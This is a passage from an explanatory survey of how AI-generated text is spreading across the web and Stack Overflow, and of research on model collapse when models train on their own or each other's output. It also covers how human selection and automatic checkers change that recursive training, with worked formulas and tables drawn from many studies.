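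Newly published pages contain more AI text. Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI in 35% of pages dated after ChatGPT's release. However, only 10–15% of pages carry a date, according to Pew Research Center's account of the method, and these may not be typical. The marketing firm Graphite, which looked only at articles and lists, headlined its result *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*.

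These figures don't measure how much of a model's training data was written by AI, because developers filter what they crawl and can give more weight to sites with less AI text. They have reason to, since repeated training on model output can contribute to model collapse.

### Fewer public questions

AI developers are also losing a source of new human writing. On Stack Overflow, programmers post problems, others answer them, and readers vote on the answers. *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026) reports that Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues (2024) found a 25% drop in activity there within six months of ChatGPT's release. Posts about the most widely used programming languages fell most.

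The remaining questions are harder. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, had a model classify a sample of questions about Python. Basic questions fell from 33% before ChatGPT to 7% three years after its release, while advanced ones rose from 15% to 54%. These are shares, so the number of advanced questions may not have risen. If the total fell by more than 72%, that number fell too.

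Easy questions declined mostly in topics that Stack Overflow already covered well. Models have probably already learned most of what could be learned from those questions, so the immediate loss may be small. People still ask public questions about new subjects. For example, the share of tags about OpenAI's API rose almost nineteenfold.

ChatGPT may not be the only cause of such declines. On a sister site for developers who use the Ethereum blockchain, questions fell from 8,316 in 2022 to 873 in 2025, according to *What Ethereum Developers Ask For, and Whether They Get It* (2026). But the cryptocurrency market also slumped in 2022–2023, and questions had already fallen by 64% in an earlier slump.

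People in some online communities kept asking each other for help after ChatGPT's release. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) rules out a fall of more than 3.4% in the communities it covers, but its main comparison ends before the summer of 2023, and chatbots have improved a great deal since then.

When a programmer asks a chatbot instead of Stack Overflow, the conversation goes into the provider's private logs. If its rules allow training on conversations, the provider can learn from the question and from any complaint about the answer, but its rivals can't. Public logs such as WildChat are a poor substitute, because most of their conversations involve much older models.

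A private chat also lacks the review by other programmers that helped make Stack Overflow useful. If the model's answer fails on the latest version of the software, no other programmer sees it and points that out.

### When people edit and check AI text

AI-written text can still contain new information from people. Suppose a programmer asks a chatbot for some code, runs it, finds that it crashes on an empty file, fixes one line and posts the result. A detector might label the whole post as AI-written, but a person supplied the corrected line and the information that the code now works.

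Detectors often can't distinguish such posts from text that nobody checked. Visokay and colleagues tested their detector on 258 essays and scientific texts that people had written with AI, where the model had typically produced 77% of the text. The detector flagged 94% of them. The 24% estimate for the web therefore includes pages to which people contributed substantially.

Some of the people posting AI-assisted text may know their subject well. *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange* (2026) attributes part of the rise in AI-typical words to regular contributors who posted answers both before and after ChatGPT's release. These contributors may have checked what they posted, or may have picked up the vocabulary from reading AI text.

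Experts can also contribute without writing the final text. In *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement* (2026), experts criticise a model's answers, and a model uses their comments to write better answers and rubrics.

People add more to an AI draft when they can check it. A programmer can test code by running it, but Schroeder and colleagues' annotators had only their own judgement and mostly accepted the model's suggestions. No study has measured how many AI-assisted web pages someone checked before publishing them.

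If a site stored both the chatbot's code and the version the programmer posted, an AI developer could see what the programmer had changed and use the two versions as a preference pair.

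## When does training on model output cause collapse?

Some of the AI-written text on web pages and in annotators' labels will end up in future training sets. The harm it does depends mostly on whether developers keep their older human data and how much new human data they add.

### What counts as collapse

Researchers use the term "model collapse" for several different problems. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions. Many of the papers did not state the definitions they used.

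| What has to happen | Example |
|---|---|
| Error rises catastrophically | A chatbot becomes useless |
| Error rises at all | A chatbot is slightly worse than one trained only on human text |
| Error grows without limit | Quality keeps falling with every new version |
| Variety shrinks towards zero | An image generator draws the same face every time |
| Distinct kinds of content vanish or blur together | Frogs and toads become one animal |
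| Rare content vanishes | A model forgets uncommon surnames |
| Invented content appears | A model writes phrases that no person would |
| More data helps less than it used to | Doubling the data no longer brings the usual improvement |

Two groups can look at the same result and disagree about whether a model collapsed. Alemohammad and colleagues trained an image generator on real faces plus a growing number of generated ones. Its error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. They called this collapse because the error had risen. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) cited the same graph as evidence that the generator had avoided collapse, because the error had stopped rising.

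Both descriptions are accurate, and a developer would want to know both. But the word "collapse" alone doesn't convey either, and *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) notes that the field still has no general definition of it.

### Bias that grows through feedback

Before chatbots were common, Google researchers watermarked the output of their translation system because they feared training it on its own translations, as Taori and Hashimoto mention in *Data Feedback Loops*.

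Taori and Hashimoto studied how much a model's bias grows in their photo-tagging loop, where the old data stays and each round adds *m* examples labelled by people and *k* labelled by the latest model. If δ is how much a model exaggerates the bias in its training data, and δ does not grow as the dataset does, then

total growth in bias ≤ δ × (m + k) / m.

For example, if each model exaggerates a bias by 1 percentage point and supplies 80% of the new labels, the bias can't grow by more than 5 points in total. If each model supplies half, the limit is 2 points.

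The size of δ depends on what the model does when it is unsure. Suppose a dataset has twice as many nurses as doctors, and some photographs don't show which job the person has. A model that always picks the more likely label calls all these people nurses, so the next dataset has a higher share of nurses. A model that labels a random two-thirds of them as nurses keeps the ratio the same.

In a test with small AI-generated images, half of which showed dogs, the model supplied 80% of the new labels, but the share of images it labelled as dogs rose by only 0.8 percentage points. The model also became more accurate because it had more data.

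A test with photographs of people went much worse. For activities in which about 70% of the people were women, the first model labelled 90% of them as women. After 16 rounds the figure was 97%, and it still reached 95% when people supplied half of the new labels. With δ at 20 points, the formula sets no useful limit, because it allows the share to reach 100%.

Taori and Hashimoto also had GPT-2, a small language model, complete sentences for 13 rounds. The average number of quotation marks per completion rose from 2.5 to 5.7 with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation, but only from 0.4 to 0.6 when the model sampled words roughly in proportion to their probability.

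### Replacing the original text

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues made the problem widely known with *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They trained OPT-125m, a small language model, on Wikipedia articles cut into 64-token pieces. The model then wrote a continuation for every piece, and these continuations became the training data for the next model.

The measure was perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely next tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. Training on the real articles had lowered it from 115 to 34. When later models were trained without any of the original text, perplexity rose. In an earlier version of the work, it levelled off 12.5–50% above the first model's, according to Schaeffer and colleagues. When each round included a random 10% of the original text, performance fell only slightly.

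The later models produced more text to which the first model would have assigned high probability, along with some text that it would never have produced. Part of the narrowing may have come from how the text was generated, because Shumailov and colleagues used beam search, which Taori and Hashimoto had found less stable than sampling.

Chance alone can also remove rare content. Suppose a fact appears in one text in 1,000, and a model has learned this rate perfectly. If the model writes 1,000 texts to train its successor, the chance that none mentions the fact is 0.999^1,000, or 37%. If that happens and the developer has discarded the older texts, no later model can learn the fact. Shumailov and colleagues call the loss of rare content early collapse. In late collapse, the output bears little resemblance to the original data and often has much less variety.

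Gerstgrasser and colleagues tested whether keeping the old data would prevent collapse. They trained models with 9 million to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. They had each model generate a new collection of the same size, then trained the next model from scratch on either the new stories alone (the replace scheme) or the new stories and all the earlier ones (the accumulate scheme).

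When each round's model output replaced the earlier training data, error on stories like the originals rose from round to round. By the eighth round, the largest model was writing about "Grandma's possibilitant". Error stayed level or fell when the output was added to the earlier data instead. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so the experiment shows that keeping the original data helps, but not that the data has to be human writing.

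Accumulation worked less well for a generator trained on photographs of faces. With replacement, the generator ended up producing much the same face in every picture. With accumulation, its faces still differed in major ways, such as gender, but it stopped producing glasses and accessories, and its error kept rising slowly.

### The simplest case: a bell curve

A small calculation shows how both kinds of damage arise. Suppose the human data follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², and the model is just an estimate of those two numbers. In each round, we draw *n* samples from the latest model, discard all older data and fit the next model by maximum likelihood, choosing the mean and variance that make the samples most probable. The new mean is the samples' average, x̄, and the new variance is their average squared distance from x̄.

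This variance tends to be too small, because samples lie closer to their own average than to the true mean:

Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² = Σ(xᵢ − μ)² − n(x̄ − μ)².

The first sum on the right has an expected value of nσ². The average of *n* samples has variance σ²/n, so the term we subtract has an expected value of σ². That leaves (n − 1)σ², and dividing by *n* gives an expected variance of σ² × (n − 1)/n. The next fit shrinks by the same factor, so

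expected variance after T rounds = σ² × ((n − 1)/n)^T.

With 100 samples, each round removes on average 1% of the remaining variance, so about 37% is left after 100 rounds (0.99^100). With a million samples, losing half would take almost 700,000 rounds. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) concludes from earlier work that this kind of shrinking is rarely a practical concern.

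Most runs lose more variance than average. In a typical run with 100 samples, only about 13% of the variance is left after 100 rounds, but a few runs keep much more and pull the average up. Dividing by *n* − 1 instead of *n* stops the average from falling, but Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance in a single run still shrinks to zero.

A simpler process shows how this can happen. If a number rises or falls by 50% with equal chance at each step, its average over all possible runs never changes. But one rise and one fall turn 1 into 0.75, so a long run almost always ends near zero. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) recommends judging collapse by single runs because a developer trains one series of models and can't average over thousands.

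### Replace and accumulate compared

Now keep the variance fixed at σ² and follow only the mean. In each round, the average of *n* samples misses the mean of the model that produced them by a random amount with variance σ²/n. If the developer replaces the data, the next model starts from the wrong mean and adds a miss of its own. Independent misses add up, so

expected squared error after T rounds = T × σ²/n.

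If the developer accumulates equal batches, the average of all the older data is the last model's mean, and the new batch makes up only 1/t of the data in round *t*. Its miss therefore moves the mean by 1/t as much and adds 1/t² as much squared error:

expected squared error after T rounds = (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/T²) × σ²/n.

This sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. Gerstgrasser and colleagues prove the same pattern for linear regression, where the error under replacement also grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

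They also consider a halfway scheme, to check whether accumulation works only because the dataset gets bigger. In round *t*, the developer discards the old data and has the latest model write *t* batches. The miss in round *t* then adds 1/*t* as much squared error as the miss in the first round. The table gives the error as a multiple of its first-round value.

| Rounds | Replace | Replace with ever larger batches | Accumulate |
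|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |
| No end | No limit | No limit | 1.64 |

Generating more data each round helps but doesn't prevent collapse, because the data still comes from a model whose mean is already wrong. Faster growth would prevent it. If the model wrote *t*² batches in round *t*, the errors would add up as they do under accumulation. *Context Collapse* (Ott, 2025) proves more generally that these simple models collapse unless the data grows fast enough or the developer keeps the earlier data.

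Accumulation limits how much the error grows but doesn't reduce it. A hundred batches of human data would cut the squared error to a hundredth of its first-round value, whereas one human batch and 99 synthetic ones leave it at 1.63 times that value.

Whether this counts as collapse also depends on the definition. If we refit the variance by maximum likelihood instead of fixing it, each new error in the estimated mean gets smaller as the variance shrinks, and the squared error of the mean levels off near σ² even under replacement. If collapse means error that grows without limit, the model hasn't collapsed, although it ends up producing nearly the same number every time.

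### How much new human data is enough?

Real developers keep finding new human data, but it arrives mixed with AI text and mostly without labels. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2026) analyzes the bell curve under these conditions, for a developer who keeps all the data and treats every sample alike.

For each round, they multiply the human share of the new batch by the new batch's share of all the data so far. If these products add up to an unlimited total over time, the model converges on the true distribution. If the total levels off, it never does. With equal batches, the new batch's share is about 1/t, which gives these results:

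| Human share of the new batch in round *t* | Round 100 | Round 10,000 | Does the model converge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 1% | 1% | 1% | Yes |
| 1/ln(t + 2) | 22% | 11% | Yes |
| 1/√t | 10% | 1% | No |
| 1/t | 1% | 0.01% | No |
| None | 0% | 0% | No |

The human share can therefore fall towards zero without collapse, as long as it falls slowly. Even with no new human data, the expected squared error of the mean stays between one and two times its first-round value. Turgeman and Tirer count that as collapse because the model never reaches the true mean, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues would count it as avoiding collapse.

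Even when training avoids collapse, the error can take impractically long to fall. If AI writes less than half of each new batch, the squared error falls about as quickly as it would with human data alone, though from a higher level. If AI writes more than half, the error falls much more slowly.

| AI share of each new batch | Data needed to halve the squared error |
|---|---|
| Under 50% | About 2 times as much |
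| 75% | 4 times as much |
| 90% | 32 times as much |
| 99% | About 1,000,000,000,000,000 times as much |

Estimates of the AI-generated share of newly published web pages range from about a third to a half, so unfiltered new text may be close to the point where progress slows. The comparison is loose because that point was calculated for a bell curve, not a language model, and because the estimates include text that people wrote and AI only edited.

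Identifying the human data becomes much more valuable once most of the text is AI-generated. With a million samples, 90–95% of them AI-generated, training only on the human samples would be as good as having about a thousand times as much effective data. A developer with a large archive from before 2022 has some of this benefit without a detector.

Turgeman and Tirer also trained an image generator repeatedly on mixed data. Whenever each batch included some real images, image quality rose above the first model's. Without real images, quality never improved, but it did not keep getting worse. When generated images made up a large share of the data, the improvement stopped after a while, which the theory does not predict. They suggest their simple model and training method may be the cause.

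Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan (2026), in *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models*, give a reason to expect such a limit. They study diffusion models, the usual kind of image generator, when each round's data consists of a share α of fresh real samples and the rest from the latest model. An error made *m* rounds ago still counts with a weight of about

(1 − α)^(2m).

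An error from ten rounds ago keeps 12% of its weight if 10% of the data is fresh, and about a millionth if half is fresh. Old errors fade, but each round can add a new one. If every round adds the same error, the total is roughly 5.3 times that error with 10% fresh data, 1.3 times with 50% and 1.01 times with 90%. The theory assumes that each round's error is small.

More fresh data can't reduce the total error below the error the model makes in a single round. Reducing it further requires a better model or better training. In Khelifa and colleagues' test with 10% fresh data, the samples became more spread out over 20 rounds, so a model can drift without losing variety.

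### When accumulation fails

Keeping old data averages out random errors, but not errors that are all in the same direction. In Taori and Hashimoto's test with photographs of people, all the human labels stayed in the dataset and people supplied half of the new ones. For activities in which most people were women, the model still came to label almost everyone as a woman, because each version exaggerated the imbalance in the same direction. It also labelled more and more people as men for activities in which most were men. A developer who tracked only overall accuracy could easily miss this.

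Accumulation also fails if the earlier data changes. In *FORTIFAI* (2025), Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues trained small Llama and Gemma models in six stages. Each stage added new human text, but the latest model also rewrote all the text from earlier stages. The dataset kept growing while its share of human text fell from 100% to about 15%, and the models got worse. The decline did not appear reliably in fewer than six stages.

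Something similar would happen on the web if site owners had chatbots rewrite their old pages and a developer collected only the current versions. Keeping earlier crawls would prevent it, and storing text is cheap compared with training on it.

Shabgahi and colleagues also tried to slow the decline without identifying the AI text. Models tend to give high probabilities to text they generated, so the researchers changed training to ignore any token to which the model already gave a probability above a threshold, such as 90%. The models could then train on 2.3 times as much synthetic data before they collapsed. The method delays collapse, but it can't restore a fact that has vanished from the data.

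### From new images to copies

Generated data can lose its variety well before its variance disappears. Shi and colleagues trained a diffusion model on 32,768 small photographs, then trained each new model only on the previous one's images. The early models generated new images, but after several rounds the models could only reproduce images from their training sets.

To measure this, the researchers calculated the average distance between each generated image and the most similar training image. The distance fell almost exponentially with each round, and it fell faster with smaller datasets. With only 1,024 photographs, the model copied training images from the start.

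The generated images increasingly gathered in tight clusters, while their overall range changed little. For example, a collection with 100 near-copies of each of ten dogs could have a similar variance to one with photographs of 1,000 different dogs, because the ten may differ from each other as much as the thousand do. But the near-copies would be much easier to memorise. The researchers measured this clustering with entropy, which falls as images crowd together. The entropy of the training images had a correlation of 0.91 with the logarithm of the distance measure, and variance was a much weaker predictor.

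Shi and colleagues report the same shift under accumulation. Because real photographs stay in the training set, the model may reproduce them, which could have legal consequences. Choosing more varied training images slowed the shift and improved quality.

### Models that train on each other's output

In most of these experiments, one model trains on its own output, but the web contains text from many models. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) analyzes a network of models based on where each one gets its training data. A model collapses if it learns, directly or through other models, from an unstable source. A model trained only on synthetic data doesn't collapse if that data comes from a stable model, so a small model trained entirely on the output of a well-maintained larger one can be safe.

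A model can also gain knowledge by training on another model's output. In *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?*, Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2026) trained two copies of the same small Llama model on a shared collection of books, adding science questions for one and grade-school mathematics problems for the other. In each of 15 rounds, the two models generated new text, and both trained on a mixture of that text and their original data.

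The table shows each model's loss, a measure of prediction error, before and after the 15 rounds.

| Model and test | Before | Original data only | Half model-written | All model-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science model on science | 2.8 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| Mathematics model on mathematics | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| Science model on mathematics | 2.0 | 2.5 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Mathematics model on science | 3.7 | 4.2 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

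When models wrote half of the data, each model got much better at the other's subject and barely worse at its own, but when they wrote all of it, the mathematics model lost much of its skill at mathematics. Results were similar with a larger Llama model, an older OPT model and groups of three models.

Part of the gain may come from human-written questions rather than the models' writing. Vu and colleagues had the models produce the new text by completing prompts from the two private datasets, so some information from those questions may have reached the other model. The same could happen on the web, where people often post their own question along with a chatbot's answer.

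The models' answers also became more similar. On science prompts, similarity rose from 0.73 to 0.88 when half of the data was model-written, where 1 means the answers have the same measured meaning. It fell slightly, to 0.70, when the models trained only on their original data. On prompts from the shared books, similarity rose from 0.50 to 0.59 even when the models exchanged no text. Models from different companies could therefore become more alike just because the companies use the same web archives.

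Some of this convergence is desirable, since two models that both learn the right answer will agree more. Convergence becomes a problem when the models share mistakes or when people want different ideas from them. A developer that uses one company's model to check another's gets less protection as the two become more alike.

### How closely do the experiments match real training?

Reviews of this research disagree sharply. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) states that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse and that recovery is nearly impossible. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that developers can easily avoid several of the most prominent collapse scenarios.

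The more optimistic view better fits what is known about pretraining. If any rise in error counts as collapse, a little synthetic data can cause collapse in a model that no user would find worse. A collapsed model can't relearn a lost fact from its own output, but a developer who still has the original data can train another model, at high cost.

The least realistic assumption is that developers discard their old data. Vu and colleagues compared developers' disclosures about three model families and found that the developers reused older collections and added new ones. Meta's Llama models went from 1.4 trillion training tokens in the first version to 15 trillion in the third. Developers can't always train on everything they have, so accumulating data and then choosing a subset is probably closest to what they do.

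Most experiments feed a model's output straight back into training, whereas developers filter web text, remove duplicates and give some sources more weight. People and automatic checkers also reject many outputs before they reach a training set, and this selection adds information that the model didn't have.

The number of rounds also differs. A company that trained a new model from scratch twice a year would need 50 years to reach 100 rounds. Cursor, with its five-hour cycle, would get there in three weeks, but each cycle includes new reactions from programmers, so the model isn't learning only from its own output.

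The theory of accumulation is too optimistic, though, in treating the truth as fixed, which would mean that an old archive never goes out of date. An archive from 2021 can preserve what people knew about medieval churches, but it contains nothing about a programming library released in 2026. If chatbots write most of what is published about that library, the human share is low from the start, and there is no older human text to make up for it. The same could apply to languages with little text online. Collapse in narrow areas like these is more plausible than a general decline, and it would be harder to notice.

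Filters can make this worse if they mistake unusual writing for poor writing. A filter that removed most AI text along with most text in a regional dialect would prevent the loss caused by AI text but leave little of the dialect in the training data.

Nobody has shown that a deployed frontier model has collapsed. Turgeman and Tirer point out that generative models are still improving dramatically, which is good evidence against a catastrophic decline. It is much weaker evidence that models are retaining rare content, because a model can improve on average while it forgets uncommon facts or writes with less variety. Schaeffer and colleagues consider the threat to rare content real. A developer could test for this loss by training two otherwise identical models, one on recent web text and one on the same text with as much AI-written material removed as possible, and comparing their knowledge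 of rare facts and the variety of their answers. No developer appears to have published such a test for a frontier model.

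## What changes when people choose which outputs are kept?

Midjourney, an AI image generator, offers four pictures for each request, and users can enlarge their favourite. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues point out in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) that JourneyDB, a public dataset, contains pictures that users chose to enlarge. A model trained on JourneyDB therefore learns from users' choices as well as from Midjourney's output. Most experiments on model collapse leave out this selection by users.

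Choosing which outputs to keep adds information because the outputs alone don't show which answers people want. Picking one of four pictures supplies at most two bits, as much as answering two yes-or-no questions. Keeping or discarding a single answer supplies at most one bit, while an edit can supply far more.

A model often can't supply even this small amount of information itself. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, trained a small model to compute eigenvalues, numbers that describe a matrix, and had it produce 50 candidate answers to each problem. At least one candidate was within 1% of the truth for 60.4% of the problems, but the candidate that the model rated most probable was that close for only 19.2%. Someone who could recognise the best candidate, even without being able to solve the problems, would have got about three times as many usable answers.

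### How selection changes the next model

Ferbach and colleagues suppose that a user sees *K* outputs from the current model and keeps one, and that the next model learns the kept outputs perfectly. The share of any output *x* then changes as follows:

new share of x = old share of x × H(x)

H(x) = average of [ K × e^r(x) / (e^r(x) + e^r(x₂) + … + e^r(x_K)) ]

- The old share is the probability that the current model produces *x*.
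- *r(x)* is a score for how much users like *x*.
- *x₂* to *x_K* are the other outputs on the screen. The model draws them at random, and the average covers all the sets it could draw.
- The fraction without the *K* is the chance that the user keeps *x*. With two outputs, it is the Bradley–Terry formula used for reward models.
- Multiplying by *K* compares that chance with a random pick. If users keep *x* exactly as often as chance would, H(x) is 1 and its share stays the same.

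H(x) can't exceed *K*, so a choice between two outputs can at most double an output's share in one round.

Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of e^r, which measures how much users like the output, rises every round by at least

((K − 1) / K) × (variance of e^r) / (highest e^r).

The guaranteed gain is therefore largest when the outputs differ widely in how much people like them, and it disappears when they all score the same. In the long run, only the outputs with the highest score remain, in the same relative proportions as in the first model. Two styles that users like equally can both last if no other style scores higher, but a style they like slightly less disappears. Selection can't produce an answer that the first model had no chance of giving.

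If users choose from a very large set of outputs, *t* rounds of selection have the same effect as reinforcement learning from human feedback with β = 1/*t*. In the earlier example of a model that agreed with a false belief, two rounds would raise agreement from 20% to 65%. A company that retrains on the outputs its users kept is therefore doing preference training, even if it never builds a reward model.

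### Two types of answer

Suppose half of a model's answers are type A and half are type B. Users see two random answers and keep an A if there is one, so they keep a B only when both are B. The share of B is therefore squared each round, falling from 1/2 to 1/4, 1/16 and then 1/256.

Now suppose that half of each round's training data is the original even mix. If *a* is the share of A, then

new a = ½ × ½ + ½ × (2a − a²).

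The share stops changing when a² = ½, which is at about 71%.

Users rarely agree so completely. The table also shows what happens if 60% of users always prefer A and 40% always prefer B, and a random user makes each choice.

| Round | Everyone prefers A | Everyone prefers A, half original data | 60% prefer A | 60% prefer A, half original data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 75% | 63% | 55% | 53% |
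| 2 | 94% | 68% | 60% | 54% |
| 3 | 99.6% | 70% | 65% | 54% |
| 10 | Nearly 100% | 71% | 89% | 55% |
| 20 | Nearly 100% | 71% | 99% | 55% |

After 20 rounds without original data, only about 1% of answers are B, although 40% of users still want B and every choice in the data was sincere. Overall, the share of answers that suit the person who asked has risen from 50% to nearly 60%, so an A/B test would show an improvement, even though that share has fallen from 50% to about 1% for users who want B.

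The original data prevents this by bringing B back every round, whatever users chose. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (2025) extends the theory to users with different tastes, and reference data has a stabilising role there too. User profiles like those Jin and colleagues tested are another remedy.

Ferbach and colleagues also prove a limit on how far a model can drift from the original data, but it holds only if the ratio of selected to original examples stays below 1/(K − 1), where K is the number of outputs people choose from. With four pictures to choose from, more than three-quarters of the training data would have to be original.

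Their experiments used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of objects and animals, with a classifier in place of human users. When the classifier favoured aeroplanes, the image generator was producing almost nothing else within ten rounds. In another test, the selection favoured images that the classifier could identify confidently, whatever they showed. The shares of the ten kinds still became increasingly unequal, because the classifier was more confident about some kinds than others. A developer who selects for clarity could therefore lose some kinds of content unintentionally. When two-thirds of the data was real photographs, the shares stayed roughly equal, and the average score still rose before levelling off.

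### When taste follows the model

People may also come to like what a model shows them. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) adds this to the theory by moving users' taste a little towards the model's average output each round. Any output with a large enough initial advantage then takes over, so the result depends on the model's starting outputs and its users' starting tastes.

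In a CIFAR-10 test with simulated users who started out preferring aeroplanes, the share of aeroplanes rose from about 10% to more than 95% in 20 rounds. When the users started out preferring cats, the model moved towards cats. The users' preferences changed by only 1% per round, so the original preference still had 82% of its weight after 20 rounds. Most of the shift probably came from users selecting which outputs to keep, as in Ferbach and colleagues' experiment.

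With 90% real photographs, the ten kinds stayed close to equal. Wei and colleagues also looked for a cheaper mix that would keep frogs, horses, ships and lorries at 8% or more each, using invented prices that made photographs of these four expensive. An even mix of real photographs met the target when it made up 80% of the data, at a cost of 65,600, but missed it at 50%. A mix chosen to favour the four kinds met the target with only 33% real data, at a cost of 44,043. A developer can therefore protect at-risk content with much less real data, but only if it knows in advance which content is at risk.

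Wei and colleagues cite Doshi and Hauser's 2024 finding that generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the variety of what people produce collectively. This finding doesn't show how much variety preference training removes, because many people using the same assistant could also reduce variety. A more direct test would be to give a model the same open-ended requests before and after preference training, sample many answers to each, and count the distinct ideas. Because losing wrong answers is an improvement, the test would also have to check whether the missing ideas were any good.

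### How accurate does a checker have to be?

Selection can also aim to remove wrong answers. Feng and colleagues calculate how well a checker must do this in a task with two possible labels, where a model trains only on the synthetic examples that the checker keeps. With unlimited data, training succeeds if the share of wrong labels before checking is below

1 / (1 + ψ/φ),

where φ is the chance that the checker keeps a right label and ψ is the chance that it keeps a wrong one. This amounts to a simple rule: right labels must outnumber wrong ones in the data that is left.

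| Checker | Right labels kept | Wrong labels kept | Highest tolerable error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Weak | 90% | 60% | 60% |
| Good | 90% | 30% | 75% |
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 100% |

For example, suppose a model gets 700 of 1,000 labels wrong. The good checker keeps 270 right labels and 210 wrong ones, which is enough for the next model to learn the right labels. If the model gets 800 wrong, the checker keeps 180 right labels and 240 wrong ones, and the next model learns to give the opposite of the right label.

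The limit is less sharp in practice. The eigenvalue model was within 1% of the truth on only 20% of problems when it gave a single answer. A new model trained on 10 million of these answers, 50 times the size of the original training set, did worse than the old one. Filtering the answers with a perfect checker nearly doubled accuracy. But a checker that passed every right answer and just over half of the wrong ones was enough for the new model to beat the old one, although the formula would require a stricter checker. This is probably because many of the "wrong" answers were close to correct, since 67% of all answers were within 2% of the truth.

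Feng and colleagues also tested news summaries. They trained Llama-2 on an eighth of a large collection of articles with human-written summaries, had it summarise all the articles, and kept an eighth of its summaries. When they kept the ones that shared the most words with the human-written summaries, a model trained on them did better than one trained on the whole human-written collection. This shows how much good selection can achieve, but it didn't reduce the amount of human writing needed, because the selection method required a human-written summary of every article.

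Llama-3 wrote better summaries than Llama-2 but was worse at choosing which ones to keep. Selecting with Llama-3 worked about as well as selecting at random, while Llama-2's own selection produced an improvement. Feng and colleagues suggest estimating φ and ψ on a sample before paying for training. Experts could provide the right answers for that sample in much less time than they would need to check everything.

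### When the checker is biased

A checker with a consistent bias can help at first and do harm later. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves for linear regression that repeated selection moves a model towards the checker's estimate. Suppose the true value is 10, the checker's estimate is 11, the model starts at 8, and each round halves the gap between the model and the checker. The model's next four estimates are 9.5, 10.25, 10.6 and 10.8. Its error falls from 2 to 0.25 in two rounds, then rises towards 1. A stricter checker changes how fast the model approaches the checker's estimate, but the model still ends up there.

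Yi and colleagues also trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it for 40 rounds on the 10% of its images that a checker rated most realistic. The generator's error on a standard measure of image quality fell to 21.2, close to the 17.6 of a generator trained on 60,000 real digits. Without a checker, quality got much worse. But the best checker had been trained on 60,000 real digits, so the generator was benefiting indirectly from human data it wasn't trained on. Checkers trained on fewer digits produced smaller gains, and some made the generator worse.

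Biased selection can cause collapse even when a developer keeps all its old data, which normally limits the damage. Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, prove this for bell curves when every round favours samples near the same target. In the example with two types of answer, suppose everyone prefers A and the developer adds each round's selected answers to a growing pool. The share of B in the pool falls from 50% to 12% by the time the pool holds ten equal batches, and to about 1% with 100. The original batch stays in the pool but makes up less and less of it. To stop the decline, the developer has to keep giving the original mix a fixed share of training.

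Qiao and colleagues considered institutions that can't share their data, such as hospitals. A hospital that treats mostly older people might discard a realistic synthetic scan of a child because it looks unlike its own records. The researchers simulated this by dividing CIFAR-10 unevenly among ten parties, each of which judged generated images against its own photographs.

After ten rounds, random selection had an error of 106 on the same kind of quality measure. Two of three existing selection methods did worse, at 115 and 116, and the third did better, at 102. All three produced less varied images than random selection, though one only slightly. Two new methods let the parties build a shared reference without exchanging their photographs, which reduced the error to 85 and 71. On photographs of faces, all the existing methods beat random selection, probably because faces are so alike that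 even a skewed sample is a useful guide.

Some people select outputs with hostile intent. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, find that the model still moves towards what honest users like if hostile users' scores for its outputs tend to rise and fall with honest users' scores. If the scores tend to move in opposite directions, this is no longer guaranteed. In a simulation where users preferred some kinds of CIFAR-10 images to others, the model still produced many images of the preferred kinds after a random 20% of the preference labels were reversed, but produced mostly the kinds users liked least when the 20% was carefully chosen.

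Adding real photographs moved the output back towards the even mix in CIFAR-10, but not towards what users preferred. Original data therefore preserves variety better than users' influence on the model. Wei and Zhang warn that removing unusual ratings could also remove a minority's sincere preferences.

### Selecting for taste or for correctness

A pass-or-fail check for correctness gives every right answer the same score. Ferbach and colleagues' result implies that right answers then keep their original proportions. If 80% of a model's valid proofs use algebra and 20% use geometry, the split should stay about the same after selection, apart from chance losses. Graders who choose the more elegant proof would instead push the model towards the method they find more elegant.

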